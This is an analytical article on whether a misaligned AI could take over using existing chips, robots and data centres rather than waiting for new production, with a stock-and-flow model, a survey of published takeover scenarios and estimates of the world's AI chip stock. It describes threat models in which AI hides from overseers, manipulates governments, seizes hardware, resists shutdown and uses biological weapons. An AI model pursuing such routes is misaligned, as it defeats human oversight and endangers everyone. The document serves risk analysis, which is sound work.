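# Could a misaligned AI rely on existing hardware instead of new production?

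## Stocks, flows and lead times

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that such systems could one day carry out a takeover, gaining irreversible control over humanity's future. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot do this. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems, among other things.

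To take over, an AI would also need chips, electricity to run them and, probably at some point, machines that can lift, drive, build or fight. The time it takes to make all this looks like a safeguard, since an AI that had to build its own factories and robots would spend months or years doing it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note on how fast robots could build more robots, argues that a faster build-up of industry would probably bring a possible takeover forward, because many routes to takeover require new physical infrastructure.

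The world already holds many chips, robots, vehicles and generators. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) raises the possibility that millions of robots are one software update away from serving an AI-enabled adversary. If new hardware takes years to make, does that delay protect people when so much hardware already exists?

The *stock* of a kind of hardware is the number of units that exist at a given date, whether in use, in storage or held as spares. The *flow* is the number of new units that manufacturers produce or install in a year. Dividing the stock by the flow gives the *years of production*, the time it would take to make the stock again at the current rate. For example, a hypothetical country with 12 million vans that adds 800,000 new ones a year has a stock equal to 15 years of production. Anyone who could use all those vans would not have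 to wait 15 years for manufacturers to build that many.

*Lead time* is the time from ordering a machine, or deciding to build a factory, to having it finished. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a robot factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint (ten to twelve is more usual) and two years or more in most Western countries. Retooling an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. They assume ordinary human engineers and managers throughout, so a very capable AI running the project might be faster.

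The last term, the *usable fraction*, is the share of a stock that an AI could control and that suits the job. It matters more than any other number below and is also the hardest to estimate.

The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that a software improvement makes all existing GPUs (the chips that run most AI systems) work better, while a hardware improvement only reaches new chips. Control by software could similarly, in principle, reach every connected machine of a type without anyone building a new one. Shulman himself, however, expects the earliest moves towards a takeover to favour actions that need a lot of knowledge and few physical resources already in hand.

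### Seizing, repurposing, buying or renting

Seizing hardware means taking control of it without the owner's consent. An AI can control many machines at once by taking over the computer that directs them. In one RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones and the control systems for water and power supplies. Seizing is quick because the machines are already built and in place. But the owner can switch a machine off, repair its software or take it back, so an AI would probably lose seized hardware faster than hardware it obtained with the owner's agreement.

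Repurposing means using existing machines or factories for something other than what they were built for. An AI could combine it with either of the other routes, for example by repurposing a truck it had seized or a factory it had bought. Repurposing widens the range of jobs a single machine can do. When a factory is repurposed, the result is a new production line with a shorter lead time. Estimates of how much this could yield vary widely. According to *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a set of rough calculations, converted car factories might be able to make a billion robots a year in under five years. Denain and Rivière, who look three years ahead and leave out robots that build robots, find five to ten million humanoids a year plausible.

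Buying or renting hardware is slower and more ordinary. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that earn money and spend it on more hardware, or that recruit human allies to rent servers and property for them. On paper the equipment would belong to people, so authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong. Rented machines also come with someone to maintain them. But an AI could buy only what is for sale. New machines come from the flow of production, where buyers have to queue, and second-hand ones come from the small part of the stock whose owners want to sell. Shulman also said that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not be enough to build a military on a national scale.

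### A yardstick

To compare old machines with new ones, suppose an AI gains control of part of a stock today and, on the same day, starts setting up a production line. After t years it has

machines at hand = S × c × f × e^(−dt) + P × (t − L)

where the second term counts only once t exceeds L. The letters stand for:

- S, the stock
- c, the share of the stock that the AI can control
- f, the share of those machines that are fit for the job
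- d, the yearly loss rate, from breakdowns, missing parts and owners who take machines back
- P, the yearly output of the new line
- L, the lead time of the new line

The product c × f is the usable fraction, and both factors can be tiny even when S is huge. Wheeled robots are an example of low f. Manufacturers made about 33 million of them in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, but most were robot vacuum cleaners, which can do very little besides vacuum. Other machines are powerful but need a human operator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if no human could do farm work, the world's combine harvesters would stand still and output would fall to zero.

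The loss rate varies just as widely. The research group AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years, or very roughly d = 0.17. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a hypothetical robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Without repairs, d would be about 52, and around 130 of 10,000 such robots would still work after a month.

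Every number in this example is invented. The stock S is 5 million machines, the AI can control 10% of them (c), and 2% of those suit the job (f). The loss rate d is 0.5 per year, so about 39% of the machines are lost in the first year. The new production line makes 20,000 machines a year (P) after a lead time of 1.5 years (L).

Five million machines sounds like an army, but the usable stock is 5,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 10,000, or half a year's output of the new line. When the line opens, about 4,700 of the seized machines are still running. New machines outnumber them after about 1.7 years, only ten weeks or so after the line starts. Changing c or f tenfold gives this:

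| Invented case | Usable at the start | Still running when the line opens | New machines outnumber old after |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10%, f = 2% | 10,000 | about 4,700 | 1.7 years |
| c or f ten times higher | 100,000 | about 47,000 | 2.8 years |
| c or f ten times lower | 1,000 | about 470 | 1.5 years |

The usable stock differs a hundredfold between the last two rows, yet the date at which new machines take over moves by only about 15 months. The lead time matters more for that date. If L is seven and a half months, the middle of the Chinese range, new machines take over after about 11 months, and if L is two years, after about 2.2 years. Before the line opens, the AI has only the S × c × f existing machines, a number that changes in proportion to c and f. The lead time therefore protects people to the extent that those machines are too few for whatever the AI is trying to do before then.

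The formula overestimates the early output of new production because it assumes that a line runs at full output from its first day, while real factories ramp up slowly. RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory of the American company Agility, has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year and currently makes between 150 and 500, according to Denain and Rivière. New factories also need workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An AI would have to find these people or replace them with machines it already has.

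A smooth loss rate can also overstate how long seized machines stay available, because it assumes that they fail one at a time. If the owners of a fleet find and fix the software flaw that gave the AI control, the AI can lose every machine in an afternoon.

The formula does not cover the case in which machines build more machines. Forethought tentatively estimates that robots directed by cheap and abundant AI labour could double in number in about a year or less. If that were right, starting with ten times as many robots would save a little over three doublings, or roughly three years, so c and f would also matter a great deal for the date. But the estimate is for a whole array of machines in factories that make parts for one another, so it would not apply to ten thousand scattered robots with no factories behind them.

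### When the stock is growing

So far S has been a fixed number, but for some kinds of hardware it grows very fast. If a stock grows by a factor g in a year and owners retire few machines, nearly all of the S/g machines from a year ago are still around, so a share 1 − 1/g of the stock is less than a year old. That share is half if the stock doubles in a year and three quarters if it quadruples. Quadrupling in a year means doubling every six months, which is the pace Denain and Rivière find for humanoid output, from a tiny base. The world's total number of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought, which gives g of about 1.12 and a share of 11%. Counting retirements makes the share larger, because replacements are new too.

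The inverse of that share is the number of years it would take to produce the stock at the latest rate. A stock that quadruples every year equals only 1.3 years of its latest output, while one that doubles every six years equals about nine. When hardware is growing fast, seizing today's stock therefore saves little time compared with a year of normal production. But an AI that waits a year finds a much larger stock without having to build any of it.

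Shulman describes this second possibility, in which people do not know that hostile AIs already control their computer systems. They go on building chip factories, computers, robots and military equipment until they give an order to a largely automated military and it does not obey. In the formula, the AI lets people supply P and bear L, and what it later takes over counts as S. Waiting is risky for the AI, because people may discover the problem or tighten security so that c falls while S rises. Still, a long lead time gives less protection if the people doing the building do not know that an AI will take over what they build.

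### Three goals

How much hardware a misaligned AI would need depends on what it would use the hardware for. Arguments about takeover often mix up different goals, three of which are worth separating.

The least demanding goal is to cause harm or gain leverage. The time involved, t, is short, perhaps days, so breakdowns hardly matter and new factories don't matter. The relevant number is how many suitable machines are in the right place at the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI hacks humanoid robots and gains "immediate leverage in the physical world". Such a scenario is most plausible for this goal, but the robots would first have to be numerous and capable enough, and the same passage calls the robotics capabilities still "looming".

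In the next case, the AI holds control while people still work. Here t runs to years, but people go on repairing machines, running power plants and making chips, willingly or not, so d stays low and the flow continues. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while they still depend on humans for key physical tasks. In the debate with Lee, Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take closer to tens of millions, following instructions through cameras and earpieces, and he doubts that they would put up with it.

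The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that taking control requires far less force than killing everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. This shows that control can be gained with few deaths. It is weaker evidence that control takes little hardware, because a German army with aircraft and tanks was already inside the country, and the threat of more bombing depended on those forces.

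The most demanding goal is surviving without people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, two of which concern hardware: control over key physical systems and the ability to keep going without human support. Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough chips, robots and industry to survive without people indefinitely. This goal has no end date, so t grows without limit, and e^(−dt) shrinks towards zero for any loss rate above zero. If chips last six years on average and are lost at a constant rate, fewer than 4% of today's would still work after twenty years. Existing machines can then only get production started, and the AI's survival depends on P.

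## What published takeover scenarios expect to use

Several researchers have described step by step how an AI takeover might happen. They intend these scenarios as illustrations, so one in which 10,000 chips are enough isn't evidence that 10,000 would suffice. But anyone who writes one has to decide which computers the AI runs on, who does the physical work, and whether those computers and workers already exist when the takeover begins.

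In the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Carl Shulman says an AI could wait in hiding while people build, as described above. But he also thinks some AIs might move sooner, because they compete with other AIs, expect newer generations to replace them, or fear discovery while they wait. Such an AI has to rely on whatever machines, people and weapons it can get quickly.

### Waiting while people build

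AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, is the most detailed story in which the AI waits before trying to take over. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, OpenBrain's AI could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, when hundreds of thousands of copies are running and senior officials rely on their advice. The AI holds back because people could probably still shut it down.

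In the race ending of AI 2027, the misaligned AI spends 2028 getting people to build the robots and factories it lacks. It convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones in which AI plans production. Large numbers of people go to work there, taking instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, converted factories in the zones make a million robots a month. The AI waits until mid-2030, when the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, to kill almost everyone with biological weapons and send drones after the survivors.

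A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the five to ten million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière find plausible within three years. The scenario counts robots of many kinds, though, and assumes that a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best human at every mental task) designs the robots and manages the factories. It puts the zones' doubling time at about a year if they ran entirely on their own, and less while they can trade with everyone else. One reference point for this estimate is that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is only a loose guide to how fast a factory could reproduce itself, because a car is much simpler than the presses, robots and control systems that made it.

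In AI 2027, people lose control before the robots arrive. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which they have any plausible chance of keeping it, and the robot factories come in 2028. After that, the data centres have political protection, because in the short version of the scenario the AI has captured the American government to such an extent that a shutdown is very unlikely. The AI needs the robots to survive without people, which is the most demanding of the three goals. Until it has enough of them, it can't kill the people who keep its power stations and chip factories running.

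The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* generalizes this order of events. Without robots, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or rule over living people. To kill everyone and keep operating, it would need robots that can run everything without human help.

The post describes a world without superintelligence or nanotechnology (here, microscopic robots that copy themselves). An AI gains power in one country behind a human figurehead, has robots build more robots, and then attacks the rest of the world. Chip factories are the main difficulty, and the build-up might take around a year. The robot economy would also have to reach a size comparable to the world economy.

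Those two estimates seem incompatible. If the country starts with 5% of the world's output and hands all of it over to robots on the first day, growing to 100% takes a little over four doublings. Finishing within a year would require a doubling every twelve weeks. At the one-year doubling time in AI 2027, it would take more than four years. Throughout that time, other countries could discover the build-up and bomb it, and according to the post, the AI is most vulnerable in this phase.

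The author allows for a possible exception if every household already owns a robot, because the AI would then only have to take over machines that people had already built and paid for.

Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes falls somewhere between waiting and moving early. It starts with the hardware that already exists when the AI is created. Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If training lasted six months, the same computers could run some 600 million copies over the next six months without the company buying more chips.

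But people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers once they understood what was happening. So Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories and make robots, drones and other military equipment. Human allies might acquire it for them, or a government might agree to a deal. The AIs could even use a company's own server farm while appearing to work for the company.

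Karnofsky sees several ways AIs could defeat humanity, which they could combine. They could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, develop extremely powerful weapons, or get into computer systems worldwide, to the point where they can disable or control most other people's equipment. The last option relies mainly on existing equipment, while building an arsenal means waiting for production.

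Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately give human-level AI only a tiny share of the available computers. He thinks this would be more dangerous in many ways than giving it a larger share, because a single AI that got loose would have little competition for all the other machines. He describes this world with Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The stock of usable computers would then be largest relative to what AI was already using.

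### Moving with what is already there

In Shulman's early branch, AIs first take over the servers they run on. People could still destroy those servers, since there are only so many giant server farms and all of them are easy to identify. So the AIs need a deterrent. Shulman thinks of biological weapons because, of all weapons of mass destruction, they depend least on large equipment such as centrifuges and uranium mines. An AI that could kill most people could deal with governments roughly as one nuclear power deals with another, and demand that nobody interfere while it builds robots that can survive without humanity.

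In Shulman's scenario, the threat gives the AIs time, and people do most of the physical work. He imagines AIs approaching countries that have fallen behind in AI and offering them technology in exchange for workers, server farms and robot factories. His historical model is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which the vast majority of the fighters who overthrew the Aztecs were local people with grievances against them.

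Existing weapons and phones do matter in this branch. The allies' weapons would become more effective with better software for finding and hitting targets. Shulman recalls casualty ratios of around 100 to 1 in the opening phases of the Iraq wars, and attributes much of this to smarter weapons. But the American side also had far more and far better aircraft and tanks, so better aim alone would do less for a poor country with old equipment. Once a government had surrendered, the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones could help an AI watch the population, without anyone having to build a new surveillance network.

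*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is much more violent. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect AI to advance so fast. In it, an AI called U3 takes control of its developer's data centres in early 2026. Copies of U3 also earn money online and spend it on hidden clusters of chips, equivalent to 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power). U3 sets up biotechnology companies whose human staff believe they work for ordinary start-ups, then tricks the United States and China into a war. Within two weeks they have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 then releases its pathogens, and by January 2027 only 3% of the world's population is alive.

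U3 hardly uses seized machines for this. In the preceding months it has filled bases on every major continent with AI hardware, batteries, excavators, concrete mixers, manufacturing machines and weapons. Members of criminal groups and cults, whom U3 has protected against the disease, do the manual work. They first make simple products such as radios, cameras and protective suits. U3 is building nuclear power plants by 2029, and robots outnumber human workers only by 2031.

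The loss rate d from the formula above helps U3 here, because the surviving armies still have their old equipment but can't find experts to repair or replace it, so they lose vehicles faster than they can make new ones. U3's supply chains are small but growing. A large stock of equipment is less useful to people, as well as to an AI, once the industry that supports it has stopped.

The takeover in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also involves a disease but unfolds more slowly. Their fictional AI, Sable, starts out on 200,000 GPUs at its developer, Galvanic, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the epidemic that follows causes cancers, and a smaller version of Sable can design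 a cure for each patient. Desperate owners lend every GPU in the world to run this smaller version. After six months a tenth of humanity has died, and the gaps in the workforce have ended all resistance to automation. The cancers come back a year later, and factories begin making humanoid robots.

A disease also leaves buildings, power lines and chip factories standing. The war in Clymer's scenario destroys some of them, and U3 hopes for a full nuclear exchange, which would have destroyed much more of what U3 could have used later.

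Some shorter scenarios have an AI seize existing drones and use them against people in power. This is the most direct use of existing hardware in these scenarios, and it serves the least demanding goal, causing harm or gaining leverage. Most drones can fly only briefly before someone has to recharge or refuel them, so without human helpers on the ground, a seized fleet might stop being a threat after a day.

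| Scenario | Computers at the start | Who does the physical work | Does the AI wait for new production before it acts? | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | The developer's data centres | Human workers, then new robots | Yes, for over two years | Control, then survival without people |
| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* | Not specified | New robots in one country | Yes, around a year | Survival without people |
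| Dwarkesh Podcast, later branch | The developers' servers | People, then new robots | Yes | Control |
| Cold Takes | Company servers, then bought or rented ones | Human allies, then robots | Partly | Control |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, early branch | The developers' servers, then those of allied states | Allied states and their workers | No | Leverage, then control |
| Clymer | The developer's data centres and hidden clusters | Recruits, with robots in the majority by 2031 | No, but it stockpiles for months | Control, then survival without people |
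| Yudkowsky and Soares | 200,000 GPUs, later nearly all GPUs | People, then humanoid robots | No | Control, then survival without people |

### Taking pieces out of the stories

Removing today's robots from any of these stories would change almost nothing about whether the AI wins. In Clymer's story, people outnumber robots by a million to one in August 2026, which implies roughly 8,000 robots worldwide. In the debate with Lee, Cotra estimates that factories are now producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so there may already be more robots than in Clymer's story.

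Without biological weapons, the takeover in Clymer's story would fail, because U3 would have only its hidden bases and recruits against every army in the world. The AIs in Shulman's early branch would lose their main deterrent, though they might still offer technology in negotiations. Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable would need another way to persuade people to accept automation. AI 2027 would hardly change until 2030, because by then everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity whenever they liked.

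Even more of the scenarios depend on persuasion. If OpenBrain's AI couldn't influence officials, governments might not build the zones, and someone might act on the warnings. Without persuasion, Clymer's U3 would have no recruits and Shulman's AIs would have no allies. Nearly every scenario also needs the data centres. If people could reliably shut them all down on the first day, little would be left except Clymer's hidden clusters and the copies of U3 that foreign intelligence services have stolen.

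The AIs that move early start with data centres similar to those of the AIs that wait, but they have stronger weapons and more help from people. In all these scenarios the AI uses existing chips instead of producing new ones, but it can almost never do the same with robots. Humans mostly do the work that robots would otherwise do, and there are already about eight billion of them.

It is unclear how little hardware a biological weapon needs. Shulman says the Soviet programme employed about 50,000 people and didn't develop that much, which he attributes to the technology of the time. Clymer's U3 needs several high-security laboratories, human staff and months of experiments, and he names the wait for experiments as its biggest bottleneck. Even so, U3 finishes in about four months something that researchers in 2024 thought was at least a decade away, a thirtyfold speed-up. The story avoids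 waiting for factories by assuming very fast laboratory science, so a reader who doubts that science could move that fast has little reason to accept that U3 could avoid the wait.

These scenarios still include a wait for new production. In Clymer's scenario, the AI attacks in 2026 but needs human workers until about 2031. Those five years come after the takeover, when nobody is in a position to make use of them. A long lead time protects people only if the AI has to finish building before it can win.

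### Do the scenarios skip the physical steps?

Sceptics often complain that takeover scenarios skip the slow, physical work. Epoch AI, a research organisation in the field, makes the same complaint in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. It thinks almost nobody estimates how long an AI would take to develop a given physical technology, or what resources it would need. It suggests starting from explicit assumptions. These could be that AIs can replace remote workers and that each needs the computing power of one H100, or they could specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and which machines they can control.

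In Clymer's scenario, an AI called U3 uses hidden clusters. On Epoch AI's example assumption, 10,000 H100s would run 10,000 remote workers, which could do the work of about 40,000 people with forty-hour weeks because they never sleep. That is the workforce of a large company, far smaller than a country's. U3 is far more capable than an ordinary remote worker, but it also does much of its thinking inside its developer's data centres, so the story depends on those staying online. Clymer doesn't explain what powers them after the economy has collapsed and most of the people who run the grid are dead.

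At first, Clymer had no ending for his scenario except an appeal to a "superintelligence of the gaps". He found it unsatisfying to say only that a superintelligence would think of something, so he tried to write a more specific ending, though he says his guesses about what would happen are probably wildly off.

Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that no amount of intelligence could simulate how material objects behave in the real world, so designers will still have to try things, fail and modify the design, as they always have. If so, the million new robots a month in AI 2027 would run into problems, because they are a new design from new production lines. Existing machines such as delivery vans and excavators have already been through years of trial and error. An AI that used one for its normal job could skip most of that process, though it would have to go through some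 of it again for an unusual job.

Lee's objection applies to existing equipment as well. In the debate with Cotra, he thinks it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. So much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that AI systems would probably have learned many of these tasks already, since automating them is profitable, and might be intelligent enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments.

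Cotra's first reply is much stronger for an AI that waits. If companies spend years automating chip factories, an AI that takes over afterwards inherits the knowledge along with the machines. For an AI that kills most of the staff in 2026, the argument has to rest on her second reply, because the AI would have to learn on the job with equipment it can't easily replace if an experiment goes wrong.

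A reader who commented on Clymer's story raised a related objection, that the surviving 3% of humanity couldn't maintain all the industry the AI needs. Three percent of eight billion is 240 million people, several times the tens of millions that Lee thinks an AI would need under its direction, so the number of survivors alone might not be a problem. But Clymer's survivors are scattered, many of them are starving, and nobody chose them for their skills. A country could have many survivors but none who know how to run its transformer factory. The objection seems right about chips and other complicated products, but weaker about radios and protective suits, which U3 starts with.

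Forethought's account of rapid industrial growth gives these scenarios some support. Forethought expects human labour under AI direction to come first and autonomous robot factories later, because directing people only requires better thinking and so could in principle spread quite quickly. The cameras, earpieces and workers already exist. AI 2027 and Clymer's story both use this arrangement, which makes their first physical steps more believable than a sudden army of robots would be. However, even perfectly directed people can only work so fast, and Forethought also mentions regulation and people's willingness to adapt as limits.

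Yudkowsky and Soares reply that arguing about any single route misses the point. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that software seems to limit today's robots more than hardware does, and that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots there will be for it to take over. They also think a superintelligence might not need robots at all. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that if people closed one route, the AI would find another, perhaps by buying robots or founding a religion.

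The point about robot numbers is sound as long as production keeps growing, and it gives reason to think the danger from existing hardware will be greater in ten years than it is now. The argument about other routes is harder to assess. Closing one route doesn't close the others, but each has physical steps of its own, and a list of possible routes isn't enough to estimate how long the fastest would take. That would require repeating Epoch AI's exercise for each route.

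The boldest reply is that an AI could survive on scrap. In this scenario, everyone is dead and one robot remains, with a working server and some solar panels. The robot builds a clumsy second robot out of car parts, the two build more, and their number keeps doubling. If that worked, the AI would need hardly any robots before it attacked, and the forum post's rule about robot infrastructure would be much too strict.

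Each copy might be worse than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first robot can build four others before it breaks down, and that each robot in a new generation builds 20% fewer than those in the last. The four robots then build 3.2 each, and the next generation builds 2.6 each. The seventh generation is the largest, with about 150 robots, but each of those builds fewer than one replacement, so the population begins to shrink. Starting with 1,000 robots instead of one would raise the peak to about 150,000 without preventing the decline. To prevent it, the robots would have to maintain their quality by making good motors, sensors and, hardest of all, chips before the salvaged ones wear out.

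## The installed base of AI chips

Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how much of a company's AI chip revenue came from each model and divides that by the model's price. To add different models together, it converts them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, using the top speed on each chip's specification sheet, measured in 8-bit operations (calculations with short, imprecise numbers) per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. The 325,000 or so H20s that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 count as only 49,000, because Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits.

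The estimates are rough, with most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals spanning about a factor of two, and the figures for Nvidia are much more reliable than those for Amazon. After Amazon published sales numbers, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a difference of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. A month later, Epoch AI (2026) found that its ownership data had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and removed another million, about 5% of the total.

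Some of the 20 million H100-equivalents weren't running yet. If chips start work three months after the sale, about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. The other four to eight million were in server factories, in transit or waiting to be installed. An AI that got hold of these would not be taking chips already in use, but it would need a building with power and cooling. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to get new hardware working in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Without a finished building, the wait is much longer. The largest sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* went from empty land to operation in a little under two years.

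### Overtaken within a year

The stock tripled during 2025, so it must have started the year at about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, and buyers added about 13.3 million. The stock therefore equals 1.5 years of production at the 2025 rate, and two-thirds of it is less than a year old. That share would be 60% if the stock had grown 2.5-fold and 71% if it had grown 3.5-fold, so an error of that size in the growth rate changes it little.

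Production was also faster at the end of 2025 than at the beginning. According to Voronoi's sales chart *Ranked*, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter and Google sold 976,000, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei far behind. Together the five sold about 4.5 million. At that pace, they could produce the equivalent of the whole existing stock in 13 months.

If someone had seized every AI chip in the world on 1 January 2026 and received no new ones, how long would it take everyone else, starting from zero, to buy more chips than were seized?

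| Sales of new chips | Others have more chips after |
|---|---|
| Stay at the 2025 average (13.3 million a year) | 18 months |
| Stay at the pace of late 2025 (4.5 million a quarter) | 13 months |
| Grow 2.5-fold a year from the pace of late 2025 | 8 months |

The last row is closest to what has happened since. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth Epoch AI estimates for 2023, and growth may be slowing further, although the evidence for this isn't statistically significant. The person who seized everything in January would have fallen behind by September.

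The rule behind the table is that someone who holds all of a steadily growing stock, and gets nothing more, is overtaken by new production in the time the stock takes to double. That is about seven and a half months for a stock that triples every year. It would be six years for the world's robots if they kept doubling at their past rate.

If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, total sales would reach about 42 million by the end of September 2026 and 53 million by the end of the year. These totals are extrapolations, but they fit two other figures from Epoch AI. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Those shipments would be a little over a fifth of that quarter's sales, the same share Google had in late 2025.

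In *Compute Forecast*, the AI 2027 supplement on chips, Dean (2025) predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The first forecast was slightly low, and the second is too if the extrapolation above is about right. So AI 2027's assumptions about chips don't look exaggerated so far.

Newer chips have improved by more than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that also accounts for a chip's memory and its links to other chips, which both matter a lot for running AI agents. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, someone who held only old chips would be overtaken in five or six months.

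All this assumes that manufacturers keep delivering chips to everyone except the AI. They might well be able to cut off a customer they distrusted, if they knew who the customer really was, because production is even more concentrated than ownership. Nvidia accounted for about two-thirds of sales in late 2025. Dean estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the relevant market for making the chips, and that SK Hynix in South Korea has about 60% of the market for the fast memory they need.

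A war over Taiwan could stop deliveries of new AI chips to everyone. Existing chips would then be the best available, and whoever held them would stay ahead for as long as the chips kept working. Seizing existing chips is therefore worth much more to an AI that can also stop production.

### Using chips without owning them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Most of the rest belonged to smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and xAI.

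The companies that develop the most capable models are a different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates of the AI chips that five of them were using in December 2025, whether or not they owned them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
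| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

They add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the operating stock if 16 million were running, or about half if only 12 million were.

The estimate of OpenAI's chips is the most solid, because OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the conversion to chips. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding servers and networks. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100s. Assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales after a short delay, Epoch AI estimates roughly 900 H100-equivalents per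 megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of these chips and rent them from cloud companies instead. A misaligned model at OpenAI would already be running on some of those 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because OpenAI put it there. An AI would therefore start with hardware that it could use without owning or seizing it.

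How much work these chips could do depends on how many each copy of the AI needs. If one H100 can run one remote worker, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, OpenAI's share could do the work of about seven million people working forty-hour weeks. Dean assumes far more efficient models by the end of 2027, with the leading company using 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That is also about one H100-equivalent per copy, so the two assumptions differ by a factor of 50 in speed alone, and Dean's copies are also more intelligent. His scenario requires a great deal of progress in algorithms, which may not come so soon.

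Running on a chip lets a model do much less than controlling it would. OpenAI's engineers decide which programs run and on how many machines, and most copies of a model answer customers' questions. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing power served users and half went to research and training. A misaligned model could do some thinking of its own during those jobs, but to start a large project it would need to launch programs that nobody had asked for. Cloud companies could then cut the power even if OpenAI did nothing.

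Developers don't fully control everywhere their models run. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on additional chips, perhaps up to a quarter as many as OpenAI uses, and OpenAI may not control what else those chips are used for. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. To stop a misaligned model everywhere, people in several companies would have to act at about the same time.

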